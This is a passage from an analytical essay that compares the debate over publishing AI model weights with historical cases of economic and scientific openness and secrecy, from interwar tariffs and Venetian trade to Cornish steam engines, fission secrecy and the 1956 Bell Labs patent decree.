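Something similar might happen among AI developers. A company with advertising or chip profits has other ways to get through a slump, as Sweden did, but a startup that can raise money only by charging for its models may have to restrict them, as Stability AI did when it ran short of cash. The Depression isn't evidence about AI, but the comparison could be tested by checking whether developers with a second business keep releasing weights through the current slump while those without one tighten their terms.

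The link between slumps and tariffs seems to have disappeared since the Second World War. Rose (2012), in *Protectionism Isn't Counter-Cyclic (anymore)*, compared seven measures of the business cycle with eighteen measures of protection in more than 60 countries over about 30 years. In one set of 85 estimates, eight were significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce about four, and all eight used the method of measuring slumps that he trusted least. The 2009 recession, the deepest in generations, brought no clear rise in protection.

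Rose's measures are imperfect. He relies heavily on how many complaints a country files at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which reflects its view of other countries' barriers more than the height of its own. He also takes seriously Bown and Crowley's finding that governments, especially the American and Australian ones, used more temporary barriers when the economy was weak. These barriers include extra duties on goods that foreign companies sell too cheaply. In developing countries, the tariffs that governments actually charge tend to fall in recessions, according to Lake and Linask (2016). They suggest that companies that want cheap imports have less to lose by spending time on lobbying during a recession.

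Rose tried to find out why slumps no longer close markets and couldn't. Countries with fixed exchange rates behaved like countries with floating ones, contrary to what the 1930s would suggest, and size, income and WTO membership made little difference. He also found that the older evidence was patchier than economists had assumed, fairly strong before 1914 but weak between the wars. Predicting that the present slump will close AI models because slumps close markets therefore relies on a rule that trade no longer follows.

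### Does openness need a dominant power?

In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, Krasner (1976) argued that trade is most likely to open when one country is much larger and more advanced than the others and still rising. Political scientists call this idea hegemonic stability. The leading country gains income and growth from open markets. It also depends on trade less than its partners do, so it would lose least if trade stopped, and it can get its way by threatening to close its market. Britain offered other countries access to its growing market, gave them a stable currency to trade in, and used its navy and army to open up parts of Latin America, Africa and India.

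Krasner tested the argument on six periods, measuring openness by tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and how far trade stayed inside regional blocs.

| Period | Leading country | Trade | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opened | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, starting to slip | Closed slightly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining | Opened | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States, already the largest | Closed | No |
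| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opened | Yes |
| 1960 to the early 1970s | United States, declining | Kept opening | No |

Krasner considered the argument fairly well confirmed, though it fit only three of the six periods he studied, which is weak support for a theory with one main cause. He amended it to explain the other three, arguing that countries were slow to react because past decisions had created groups that defended those decisions. Free trade strengthened London's bankers and Britain's exporters and ruined many of the farmers who would have wanted tariffs, so Britain stayed open long after it had lost its lead. The United States had protected its industries for a century, and in the 1920s those industries could still get tariffs from Congress. Policies changed only after a shock such as the Depression or a world war.

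His explanation of the misses makes the theory hard to refute, since a delay can account for almost any mismatch. But the delay may be the most useful part of the theory for AI. Open weights have also created companies that depend on them, including those that host the models, sell chips to run them or build products on them. Many of these companies signed the July letter against restrictions. They can lobby a government not to restrict open models, but they have much less power to make Meta or Alibaba publish the next one.

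The main argument fits AI poorly, since followers have been more open than leaders. One reason is that releasing a model for free differs from opening markets. When Britain cut its tariffs, it got cheaper food, and treaties such as the one with France in 1860 gave it customers for its factories. A developer that publishes its weights gets no right to anyone else's, and its competitors can use the model too. The leading country also gained power from trade because it could threaten to stop trading. A developer that publishes weights can no longer threaten to withdraw them, whereas the American government was able to take Claude Fable 5 away from its users in June.

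Selling worldwide access to a closed model resembles free trade more than publishing the weights does. OpenAI and Anthropic want foreign customers, much as British cotton manufacturers did, and keep the means of production at home. Krasner was writing about goods, and he warned that openness in technology might harm an advanced country in the long run by giving competitors the knowledge to build their own industries. His theory therefore gives a leading AI company no reason to publish weights.

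A leading government might have a reason to support open models. The Trump administration wanted American open models to become the world's standard, and a country can gain influence from a widely used technology even if the company that made it loses sales. But the government doesn't own the models, and a foreign user who has downloaded one can keep using it without the United States.

Richard Baldwin and Michael Yaziji, professors at the business school IMD, argue nearly the opposite of Krasner in IMD's *What open-source models can teach us about global trade* (2025). Comparing world trade with open-source software, they argue that openness does best when skills and resources are widely spread, and that closing becomes tempting when one country controls something the others need, such as advanced chips. This fits AI somewhat better than Krasner's argument does, because the developers with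 the strongest models are the ones that withhold them, but the essay offers no systematic data. Krasner partly agreed with their point, since he also expected a world of many small, highly developed countries to be fairly open.

### How Venice's merchants closed their own system

Openness can also end because the people it made rich turn against it. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) describes how this happened in medieval Venice. The growth of long-distance trade first enriched a broad group of merchants, who used their wealth to limit the power of the doge, the city's ruler. In 1032 they stopped the office from being hereditary, as it had become in practice, and in 1172 they established a parliament.

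They also developed a contract called the colleganza. An investor who stayed in Venice supplied goods or money, a travelling merchant took them abroad, and the two shared the profit. A young man without capital could therefore get rich by making risky voyages.

From 1297 a small group of very wealthy merchants began to shut others out, Puga and Trefler write. Over almost four decades the merchants made seats in parliament hereditary and put up barriers to the most profitable parts of long-distance trade. Puga and Trefler traced the change using the names of 8,178 parliamentarians and their families' use of the colleganza before and after 1297. They also linked the families to 6,959 marriages between 1400 and 1599, and found that powerful families used marriage to monopolise the galley trade. Families that were powerful before 1297 clearly gained the most, and inequality became extreme.

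The records are unusually good for the period, but they come from one city, and other Italian cities had different politics. The starting date is also debatable. The historian Frederic Lane pointed out that the Great Council, the city's parliament, grew after 1297, so the reform may have begun as a way to admit more families and become a barrier only later. Puga and Trefler's argument depends more on their longer record of marriages and trade than on the year the barrier arose.

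AI's history partly resembles Venice's. OpenAI built its first GPT models on a design that Google had published, and both companies now disclose less about their own methods. But Venice's rich families closed trade by changing the law, so that outsiders couldn't take part however good they were. An AI company that withholds its weights is like a merchant who kept his prices and routes secret, which would not have stopped others from trading, because other developers remain free to publish their own weights.

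The comparison with Venice would be much closer if leading labs obtained rules that newcomers or open developers couldn't meet. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly lobbying in private for limits on Chinese open models. Costly audits could have a similar effect, whatever their safety benefits, if small developers had to pay for them too. So far the evidence is mixed. The proposed American audit rules would spare smaller companies, and the White House exempted open models from its tests.

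Puga and Trefler's explanation also depends on how wealth was distributed. Trade at first spread money among many merchants, and later concentrated it. If that part of the explanation applies to AI, how long openness lasts may depend on whether open models keep creating profitable new companies or leave most of the money with a few firms that own the computing power. This is an inference from one medieval city, which is a weak basis for a forecast.

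### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial technology at home. A law of 1718 punished anyone who recruited skilled workers to go abroad, and a worker who ignored an order to return could lose his property rights in Britain. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of textile machinery, and it later extended the ban to plans, models and many of the tools used to make iron and steel. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824. From 1825 it let officials license some machinery exports, and in 1843 it removed the remaining ban.

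The historian David Jeremy concluded in *Damming the Flood* (1977) that Britain's laws against exporting machinery and the emigration of skilled workers largely failed from 1780 onwards. Smugglers could take a machine apart and ship the pieces under a false description, and officials had little chance of catching a skilled worker who lied about his trade. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States in 1789 without machines or drawings, and by the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, visited British mills between 1810 and 1812 and afterwards had a power loom built in Massachusetts. The English mechanic William Cockerill set up as a machine builder in what is now Belgium.

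These are famous successes, and the attempts that the laws prevented left fewer traces. The bans may have delayed some rivals and made copying more expensive, but the size of any delay is uncertain because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

The bans ended partly because interests within Britain had changed. Cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the best machines from foreign competitors, but machine makers wanted to sell abroad. Once foreign workshops could build similar equipment, the ban lost the machine makers orders while keeping little secret. The same reasoning partly applies to Meta's release of Muse Spark 1.2, since free models of similar or greater strength were already available.

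Model weights are harder to control than spinning machines were because they are easier to copy. Someone who obtained a machine still needed a workshop, materials and a person who could maintain it, and had to repeat most of the work to make a second one. Anyone who has a model's weights can make an exact copy for almost nothing. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit internet connection can transfer in a little over three hours. One leak or release can therefore supply everyone.

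Unpublished weights may be easier to guard than British industry was. Customs officers had to watch every port, and thousands of workers carried the knowledge in their heads. A closed developer can keep its weights on a limited number of machines and record who uses them. The British experience therefore doesn't show that controls on unpublished weights must fail. But controls on published weights look even less promising than Jeremy's evidence suggests, because people can get those weights without smuggling.

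AI researchers are a closer counterpart to the emigrating artisans. Someone who leaves a lab can't memorize the weights but can remember which training methods worked. All eight researchers who wrote the Transformer paper left Google. China's draft rules would cover training methods as well as weights, much as the British bans came to include plans and models of machines. The machines correspond better to AI chips, which are physical, hard to make and possible to stop at a border. Anyone who downloads a large model still needs chips to run it.

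### What made open trade last, and whether AI has it

One way governments have overcome the temptation to cheat on trade agreements is reciprocity, in which each side opens its market in return for the other's opening. In 1934 the US Congress allowed the president to cut tariffs in exchange for cuts by other countries. By 1945 the United States had signed treaties with 27 countries, and Krasner reports that the American concessions covered 64% of the items subject to tariffs and cut the rates by an average of 44%. Exporters who gain from such a treaty have a reason to defend it at home.

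The 1934 law also moved tariff decisions from Congress, where each industry could lobby for its own tariff, to the president, who was less exposed to pressure from any one industry. OpenAI's structure, in which a non-profit with a public mission controls the company, had a similar aim. That structure may have influenced other decisions, but it didn't keep OpenAI's main models open.

Governments also bind themselves to a maximum tariff, usually with room to move below it. An escape clause lets them temporarily go back on a promise when an industry is in trouble. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study how to design such a clause when only the government knows how much pressure it faces at home. An agreement that allows such exceptions may survive a crisis that would end a stricter one.

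An AI developer could make a comparable promise to publish each model's weights after a fixed time, unless an independent test found the model too dangerous. The Manhattan Institute's proposal to exchange antitrust protection for regular releases comes closest. Companies' actual promises have been looser. Meta kept its promise about Muse Spark 1.2, but that promise covered only one model, and Meta had withheld the weights of earlier models after years of praising openness.

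Licences bind a developer more firmly, though only for what it has already released. Under Apache 2.0, a developer can't withdraw the rights it has granted to people who keep to the terms, but it doesn't have to publish its next version. Copyleft software licences add a form of reciprocity by requiring anyone who distributes a modified program to share the source code on the same terms. The permissive licences common for AI models don't require this, and it is uncertain how well such a condition would hold if copyright turned out not to cover weights.

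Investment can sustain an agreement without any legal promise. *Gradualism in Free Trade Agreements* (Chisik, 1998) models two countries that open up gradually. As each builds factories to serve the other, it has more to lose from a trade war, so lower tariffs become possible over time. People who build on an open model make similar investments in tools and training. In Chisik's account both countries would suffer if trade stopped, whereas when a developer stops releasing its models openly, most of the harm falls on its users. They can keep the old version, which reduces both their loss and their reason to protest.

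Retaliation is the hardest device for AI developers to copy from trade. A country can raise tariffs on just the partner that cheated. To punish Meta for closing its models, DeepSeek would have to withhold its weights from everyone, or write a licence that excluded Meta and then check whether Meta obeyed it.

The same lack of reciprocity protects open models from one danger that open trade faces. Tariffs spread in the 1930s partly because each country's barriers gave its partners a reason to raise their own. World Commerce Review describes a current debate about whether free trade can survive without its largest participant, the United States. IMD gives the encouraging example of a Pacific trade agreement that Japan and the other remaining members completed after the United States withdrew. When one AI developer stops publishing weights, the others don't lose anything they were receiving in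 exchange for publishing their own. A company that keeps publishing may even gain, because it has one fewer competitor offering free models.

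## When have inventors and scientists shared knowledge, and when have they hidden it?

No treaty requires AI developers to publish. Inventors and scientists have often shared knowledge without such a requirement, but they have also hidden a great deal. Their history is a closer guide to AI than trade is, because knowledge, unlike traded goods, stays with the people who share it.

### Why scientists began to publish

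Medieval Europeans who studied nature had little reason to publish. Alchemists believed that ordinary people should not have knowledge that gave power over material things. Craftsmen guarded their recipes, sometimes because their guilds required it, and merchants hid new trade routes. In the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, a community formed whose members disclosed discoveries quickly and credited whoever announced them first. David (2001), in *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'*, argues that this change came from how scholars earned their living, and not only from new ideas about nature.

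Kings and nobles paid scholars partly for useful work, such as surveying, draining land and improving weapons, and sometimes needed to keep the results secret. They also wanted the prestige of employing famous people, which required publicity. In 1610, Galileo announced that he had found moons around Jupiter and named them after the Medici family. He then urged his patron, the Grand Duke of Tuscany, to give telescopes to other rulers so they could see the moons for themselves.

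As scholars used more mathematics, patrons found it harder to judge them. A duke could decide whether he liked a painting but not whether a proof was correct, and a fraud at his court would embarrass him. Patrons therefore came to rely on other experts, who could judge only work they had seen. Mathematicians began to write to each other about new techniques, set public puzzles and hold open contests. A scholar who disclosed his results improved his chances of a post.

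David adds that Europe's many rival courts strengthened the scholars' position. Scholars rarely got enough money from one patron, so they looked for several, and patrons competing for them had to allow them more independence. He contrasts this with imperial China, which had a single political authority and, in his view, plenty of talent but no open science. This is only one comparison, though, and China differed from Europe in many other ways.

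The history of learned societies partly supports David's account. Europeans founded about 2,500 of them between 1500 and 1800, including at least 700 in the sixteenth century, and most had interests broader than science. Scientists adopted a kind of organisation that already existed, so new scientific ideas probably didn't create it. But this history also suggests that the difficulty of judging mathematicians was only one source of openness.

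Research methods don't require openness, since a scientist can use the same ones in a university and in a secretive company laboratory. In *Understanding the emergence of 'open science' institutions*, David (2004) calls open science a "fragile cultural legacy" of western Europe's history.

### Blast furnaces and mine engines

Companies have sometimes shared technical knowledge with competitors. Allen (1983), in *Collective Invention*, described how ironmakers in Cleveland, in north-east England, told each other about the design and performance of their blast furnaces between 1850 and 1875, both in conversation and through engineering societies. When one company built a slightly taller furnace or blew in slightly hotter air, others copied the change if it saved fuel. Furnaces grew from about 50 feet tall to 80 feet or more over the period, although the companies spent little on research.

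A better-documented case comes from the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, which used steam engines to pump out water. Coal came by sea from Wales and was expensive, so mine owners cared about an engine's duty, the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. The best engines of the older Newcomen type reached a duty of about 9 or 10 million. James Watt's design, which he patented in 1769, eventually reached 26 million.

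Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine a third of the money it saved on coal. If a mine switched from an engine with a duty of 9.45 million to one with a duty of 26 million, it would use 64% less coal. For every £1,000 it used to spend on coal, it would pay about £363 for coal and £212 to Boulton and Watt. The mines welcomed these terms at first but later resented them, partly because the payments were highest in winter, when the mines produced least. Boulton and Watt also refused to license their invention to local engineers who wanted to improve it. Some mines installed unlicensed engines, and Boulton and Watt won the resulting court case in 1799, a year before the patent expired.

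Nuvolari (2001) reports in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* that after James Watt's steam engine patent expired in 1800, Cornish mine owners enjoyed the savings on royalties and neglected their engines for about ten years. In 1811, a group of mine managers started a monthly report to spread the best methods and make engineers compete. Joel Lean, a respected colleague, compiled it, listing each engine's design, operation and duty (foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal). In 1812, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine that became the standard design, and he didn't patent it. The average duty rose from 28 million in 1821 to over 50 million by 1844, and the best engines passed 100 million.

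The order of events suggests that free use of Watt's design was not enough and that the reports helped. But high-pressure steam arrived at almost the same time, so the reports can't be the only cause. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, mostly because patenting boomed elsewhere. The number of Cornish patents fell only from 12 to nine. Still, nine patents in 40 years is very few for a county that had perhaps the country's best steam engineers.

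Nuvolari identifies three conditions that made sharing attractive, apart from the bad memories of Boulton and Watt.

- **Experiments were risky and theory was weak.** Engineers couldn't calculate how a new engine would perform. They had to extrapolate from existing ones, so each additional report made the next design less of a gamble.
- **Owners gained from their neighbours' success.** Investors often held shares in several mines, so they cared about the district as a whole. Better engines also made Cornish ore more valuable, much as better furnaces raised the value of Cleveland's iron mines.
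- **Engineers worked for many employers.** Mines hired them for one engine at a time, and a good figure in Lean's report helped an engineer win the next job.

Sharing was also safer because one mine's cheaper pumping did not take away another's customers. The mines all sold metal on a wide market, and how much each could sell depended mostly on its ore. But Cornwall produced about two thirds of the world's copper in the 1820s, so if better engines had greatly increased its output, they could have lowered the price for every mine.

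### Why sharing often ended

Bessen and Nuvolari (2019), in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, offer a more general explanation of why companies can share knowledge and still profit. A new technology often exists alongside an older, more expensive one for decades, because something limits how fast the new one can spread. During that time, the costs of producers using the old technology largely determine the price.

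Suppose, with invented figures, that handloom weavers need 10 cents a yard to stay in business and power looms can't yet supply everyone, so cloth sells for 10 cents. A mill with power looms makes it for 6 cents, then finds a way to make it for 5.

| Situation | Price of cloth if the mill keeps the improvement secret | Profit per yard | Price if the mill shares it | Profit per yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
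| Handlooms still supply part of the market | 10 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Power looms have replaced handlooms, and anyone can build them | 6 cents | 1 cent | 5 cents | 0 |

While handlooms are still in use, a mill loses nothing by sharing its knowledge and may learn something in return. Once handlooms are gone, a mill can earn more than an ordinary return only by keeping its knowledge secret.

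Bessen and Nuvolari found this pattern in two American industries, including textiles. Textile mills shared many of their power-loom designs between about 1817 and 1833. Weaving a yard of coarse cloth took 39.6 minutes on a handloom, but 8.3 minutes on the power looms of 1835. The Boston Manufacturing Company at first patented its machines and sold licences, which brought in $8,354 from 1817 to 1823. Over the same years it paid $718,000 in dividends, mostly from making cloth, so it gave up licensing. After power looms had replaced handlooms for ordinary cloth, inventors patented all the significant improvements of the 1840s and 1850s.

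American steelmakers using the Bessemer process, a fast way to turn iron into steel, shared knowledge within a group of licensed companies. Their engineers met often and moved between mills, and each company had to let other licensees visit. The gap between the price of a ton of steel rails and the cost of the iron in it fell by 78% between 1867 and 1877. That year, when steel first accounted for more than half of American rails, the companies formed a new patent pool and closed it to newcomers.

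Cornwall fits the explanation less neatly. Sharing there faded as cheaper foreign ore ruined the mines, not because a new technology replaced an old one. Watt, in the same county, also seems to be a counterexample. His engine existed alongside the older Newcomen engines for decades, yet he enforced his patent as strictly as he could. Bessen and Nuvolari's explanation allows for this, because it shows only that sharing can be harmless, and an inventor who can license cheaply still does better by charging.

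Watt and the mine owners differed in what they sold. The owners earned their money from copper and tin, so a better engine lowered their costs, whereas Boulton and Watt earned theirs from the engine. In AI, OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Boulton and Watt, while Nvidia and Alibaba are more like the mine owners.

### Where secrecy worked

Inventors have also relied on secrecy where a product did not reveal how to make it. The economic historian Petra Moser studied inventions shown at the great exhibitions of the nineteenth century, including unpatented ones that patent records miss. In countries without patent laws, inventors concentrated on industries where secrets were easier to keep, such as food processing and scientific instruments. She found evidence that patent laws changed which industries innovation went into, but no evidence that they increased the amount of it. Even in Britain, which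 had patents, 89% of the exhibits at the Great Exhibition of 1851 were unpatented.

Chemical companies patented more as their secrets became easier to discover. Early in the nineteenth century, a competitor could buy a dye without being able to work out what was in it. Advances such as the periodic table, first published in 1869, made chemical analysis much more reliable. In *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, Moser (2011) studied American exhibits at four world fairs between 1851 and 1915. She found that chemical innovation became less geographically concentrated after patenting increased, and that changes in where chemicals were produced did not explain this. A likely reason is that patents published knowledge that would otherwise have spread mostly in person.

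Distillation has affected AI somewhat as chemical analysis affected chemicals, because a company can no longer sell the product without exposing part of its value to copying. But a chemist could learn from analysis what a substance contained, while distillation passes on some of a model's skill without revealing how the developer produced it.

Chemical companies responded to easier copying by turning to patents, which required them to describe their inventions publicly. AI methods are harder to patent, so AI companies have so far responded by disclosing less.

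### When physicists agreed to stay silent

War and governments can override inventors' own incentives to share or hide knowledge. In January 1939 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, published evidence that uranium atoms could split, a process soon called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing that physicists withhold results on the neutrons released by fission, since these particles could keep a chain reaction going.

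Enrico Fermi, who worked at Columbia University, disliked the idea of withholding results but went along with it for a while. Joliot's team in Paris did not agree to it and published in March and April. There was then no point in the Americans withholding their own results, so they published as well.

A second attempt worked better. In June 1940 an American journal reported the discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit arranged for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay publication. Most agreed, and several papers didn't appear until after the war. By the time Breit made this arrangement, Germany had occupied Paris, and most physicists still working on fission outside Germany wanted the same side to win. They also relied on a few journals, so one committee could oversee nearly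 all their papers.

The US government later replaced the voluntary system with law. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, kept its work secret, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information on making nuclear weapons, whoever had produced it.

Silence about fission research also revealed information. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942. An AI lab that suddenly stops writing about a subject may give rivals a similar hint.

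AI developers are more like the physicists of 1939 than those of 1940. They compete across borders, and any of them can publish a paper or a model on its own website. An agreement to withhold dangerous methods would therefore fail if one capable developer refused, unless governments enforced it.

### What scientists lost after 1914

The First World War cut links between scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its allies. After the war, Allied academies excluded German scientists from international bodies until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger's *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018) used this break to measure how much scientists depend on other people's best work. Comparing scientists in normal times wouldn't show this, because the most productive ones tend to cite each other anyway.

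Iaria and colleagues compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the other side in World War I with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, scientists cited recent foreign work less often, and the titles of papers on the two sides became less similar. Scientists who had depended on foreign research then became less productive than the others. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Scientists cut off from foreign research also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents, and the study found a steep fall in work that earned a Nobel nomination.

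The comparison accounts for hardships that affected all scientists equally, such as a general lack of money. It can't fully rule out that the war did more damage to fields that depended on foreign work. But the larger effect for the very best research suggests that losing the knowledge itself harmed scientists' work.

If AI research works similarly, a few secretive labs at the frontier could hold back other researchers more than their small share of papers suggests. An American ban on Chinese models, or a stricter Chinese export rule, could do similar harm if it also stopped researchers from reading each other's work. The current proposals mostly concern models and unpublished methods, and scientists in both countries can still read published papers.

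### Forced openness at Bell

A government can also force a company to share. AT&T's Bell System ran most of America's telephone network, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. While the case was pending, Bell taught other companies to make transistors for an advance payment of $25,000. A consent decree settled the case in January 1956 and required Bell to license all its existing patents, about 7,800, without royalties. It also kept Bell out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

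*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents owned by other companies. Citations of Bell's patents rose after the decree, by about 17% in an early version of the study, and small, young companies accounted for most of the increase. Citations rose only outside telecommunications equipment. In that market, Bell still bought almost everything from its own manufacturer, so newcomers could use the technology but had few customers.

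The decree supports the view that free knowledge helps newcomers most in markets that the company sharing it doesn't control. But it is a limited guide to a rule forcing AI developers to open up. Bell's patents already described its inventions to the public, and the decree made them free to use. AI developers protect their models mainly by keeping the weights and methods secret, so a comparable order would have to make them hand over unpublished material, and a regulator would find it harder to check that they had handed over everything.

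### Which conditions for sharing hold among AI developers?

The condition that fits AI best is that experiments are expensive and uncertain. Engineers cannot predict from theory exactly how a new design will perform, and a full training run is an expensive way to find out. DeepSeek's account of the approaches that failed for R1 saves other developers money, much as Lean's reports did for Cornish engineers. However, a large lab can test many ideas on small models before training a big one, so it learns less from a rival's report than a Cornish engineer with a handful of engines did. This may be why smaller labs have more reason to pool results.

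Developers that sell API access compete for the same programmers and businesses around the world, so they don't meet the condition on customers. Their users can switch much more easily than a Cornish mine could find new copper. The condition holds better for companies that use AI inside another business, such as Meta's advertising, and for public institutes that have no customers to lose.

Shared ownership exists in AI but encourages less sharing of knowledge than it did in Cornwall. A Cornish investor with shares in ten mines wanted all ten to pump water cheaply. Alphabet is a large shareholder in Anthropic but has much more at stake in its own Gemini models, so it has little reason to give Anthropic Google's training methods. Nvidia comes closest to the Cornish investor because it gains from nearly every developer's success, and it publishes its own training recipes.

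Bessen and Nuvolari's condition for sharing, that something keeps the new technology scarce, partly holds for AI. AI is replacing more expensive human work, and a chip shortage limits how much developers, especially Chinese ones, can sell. But their explanation assumes many sellers of an identical product. OpenAI and Anthropic charge more because their models are better, so they would lose money if rivals matched those models, even in a shortage. If chips become plentiful, developers of open models will also have less reason to share.

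David's condition for openness, that the person paying can't judge the expert, mostly doesn't hold for AI developers. A company can try a model on its own work before paying much for it, and independent testers publish scores, so a developer can prove a model's quality without explaining how the model was made. A new lab that has no model yet still needs papers to convince investors, as young mathematicians once needed publications to convince princes.

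The reputations of individual experts matter in AI as they did in Cornwall, since researchers still gain from publishing. But the Cornish mines controlled the reports and hired engineers from outside, whereas an AI lab employs its researchers and can forbid them to publish. Leaderboards rank AI models in public, as Lean's report ranked engines. Lean's report also described how each engine worked, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish such descriptions of their best models.
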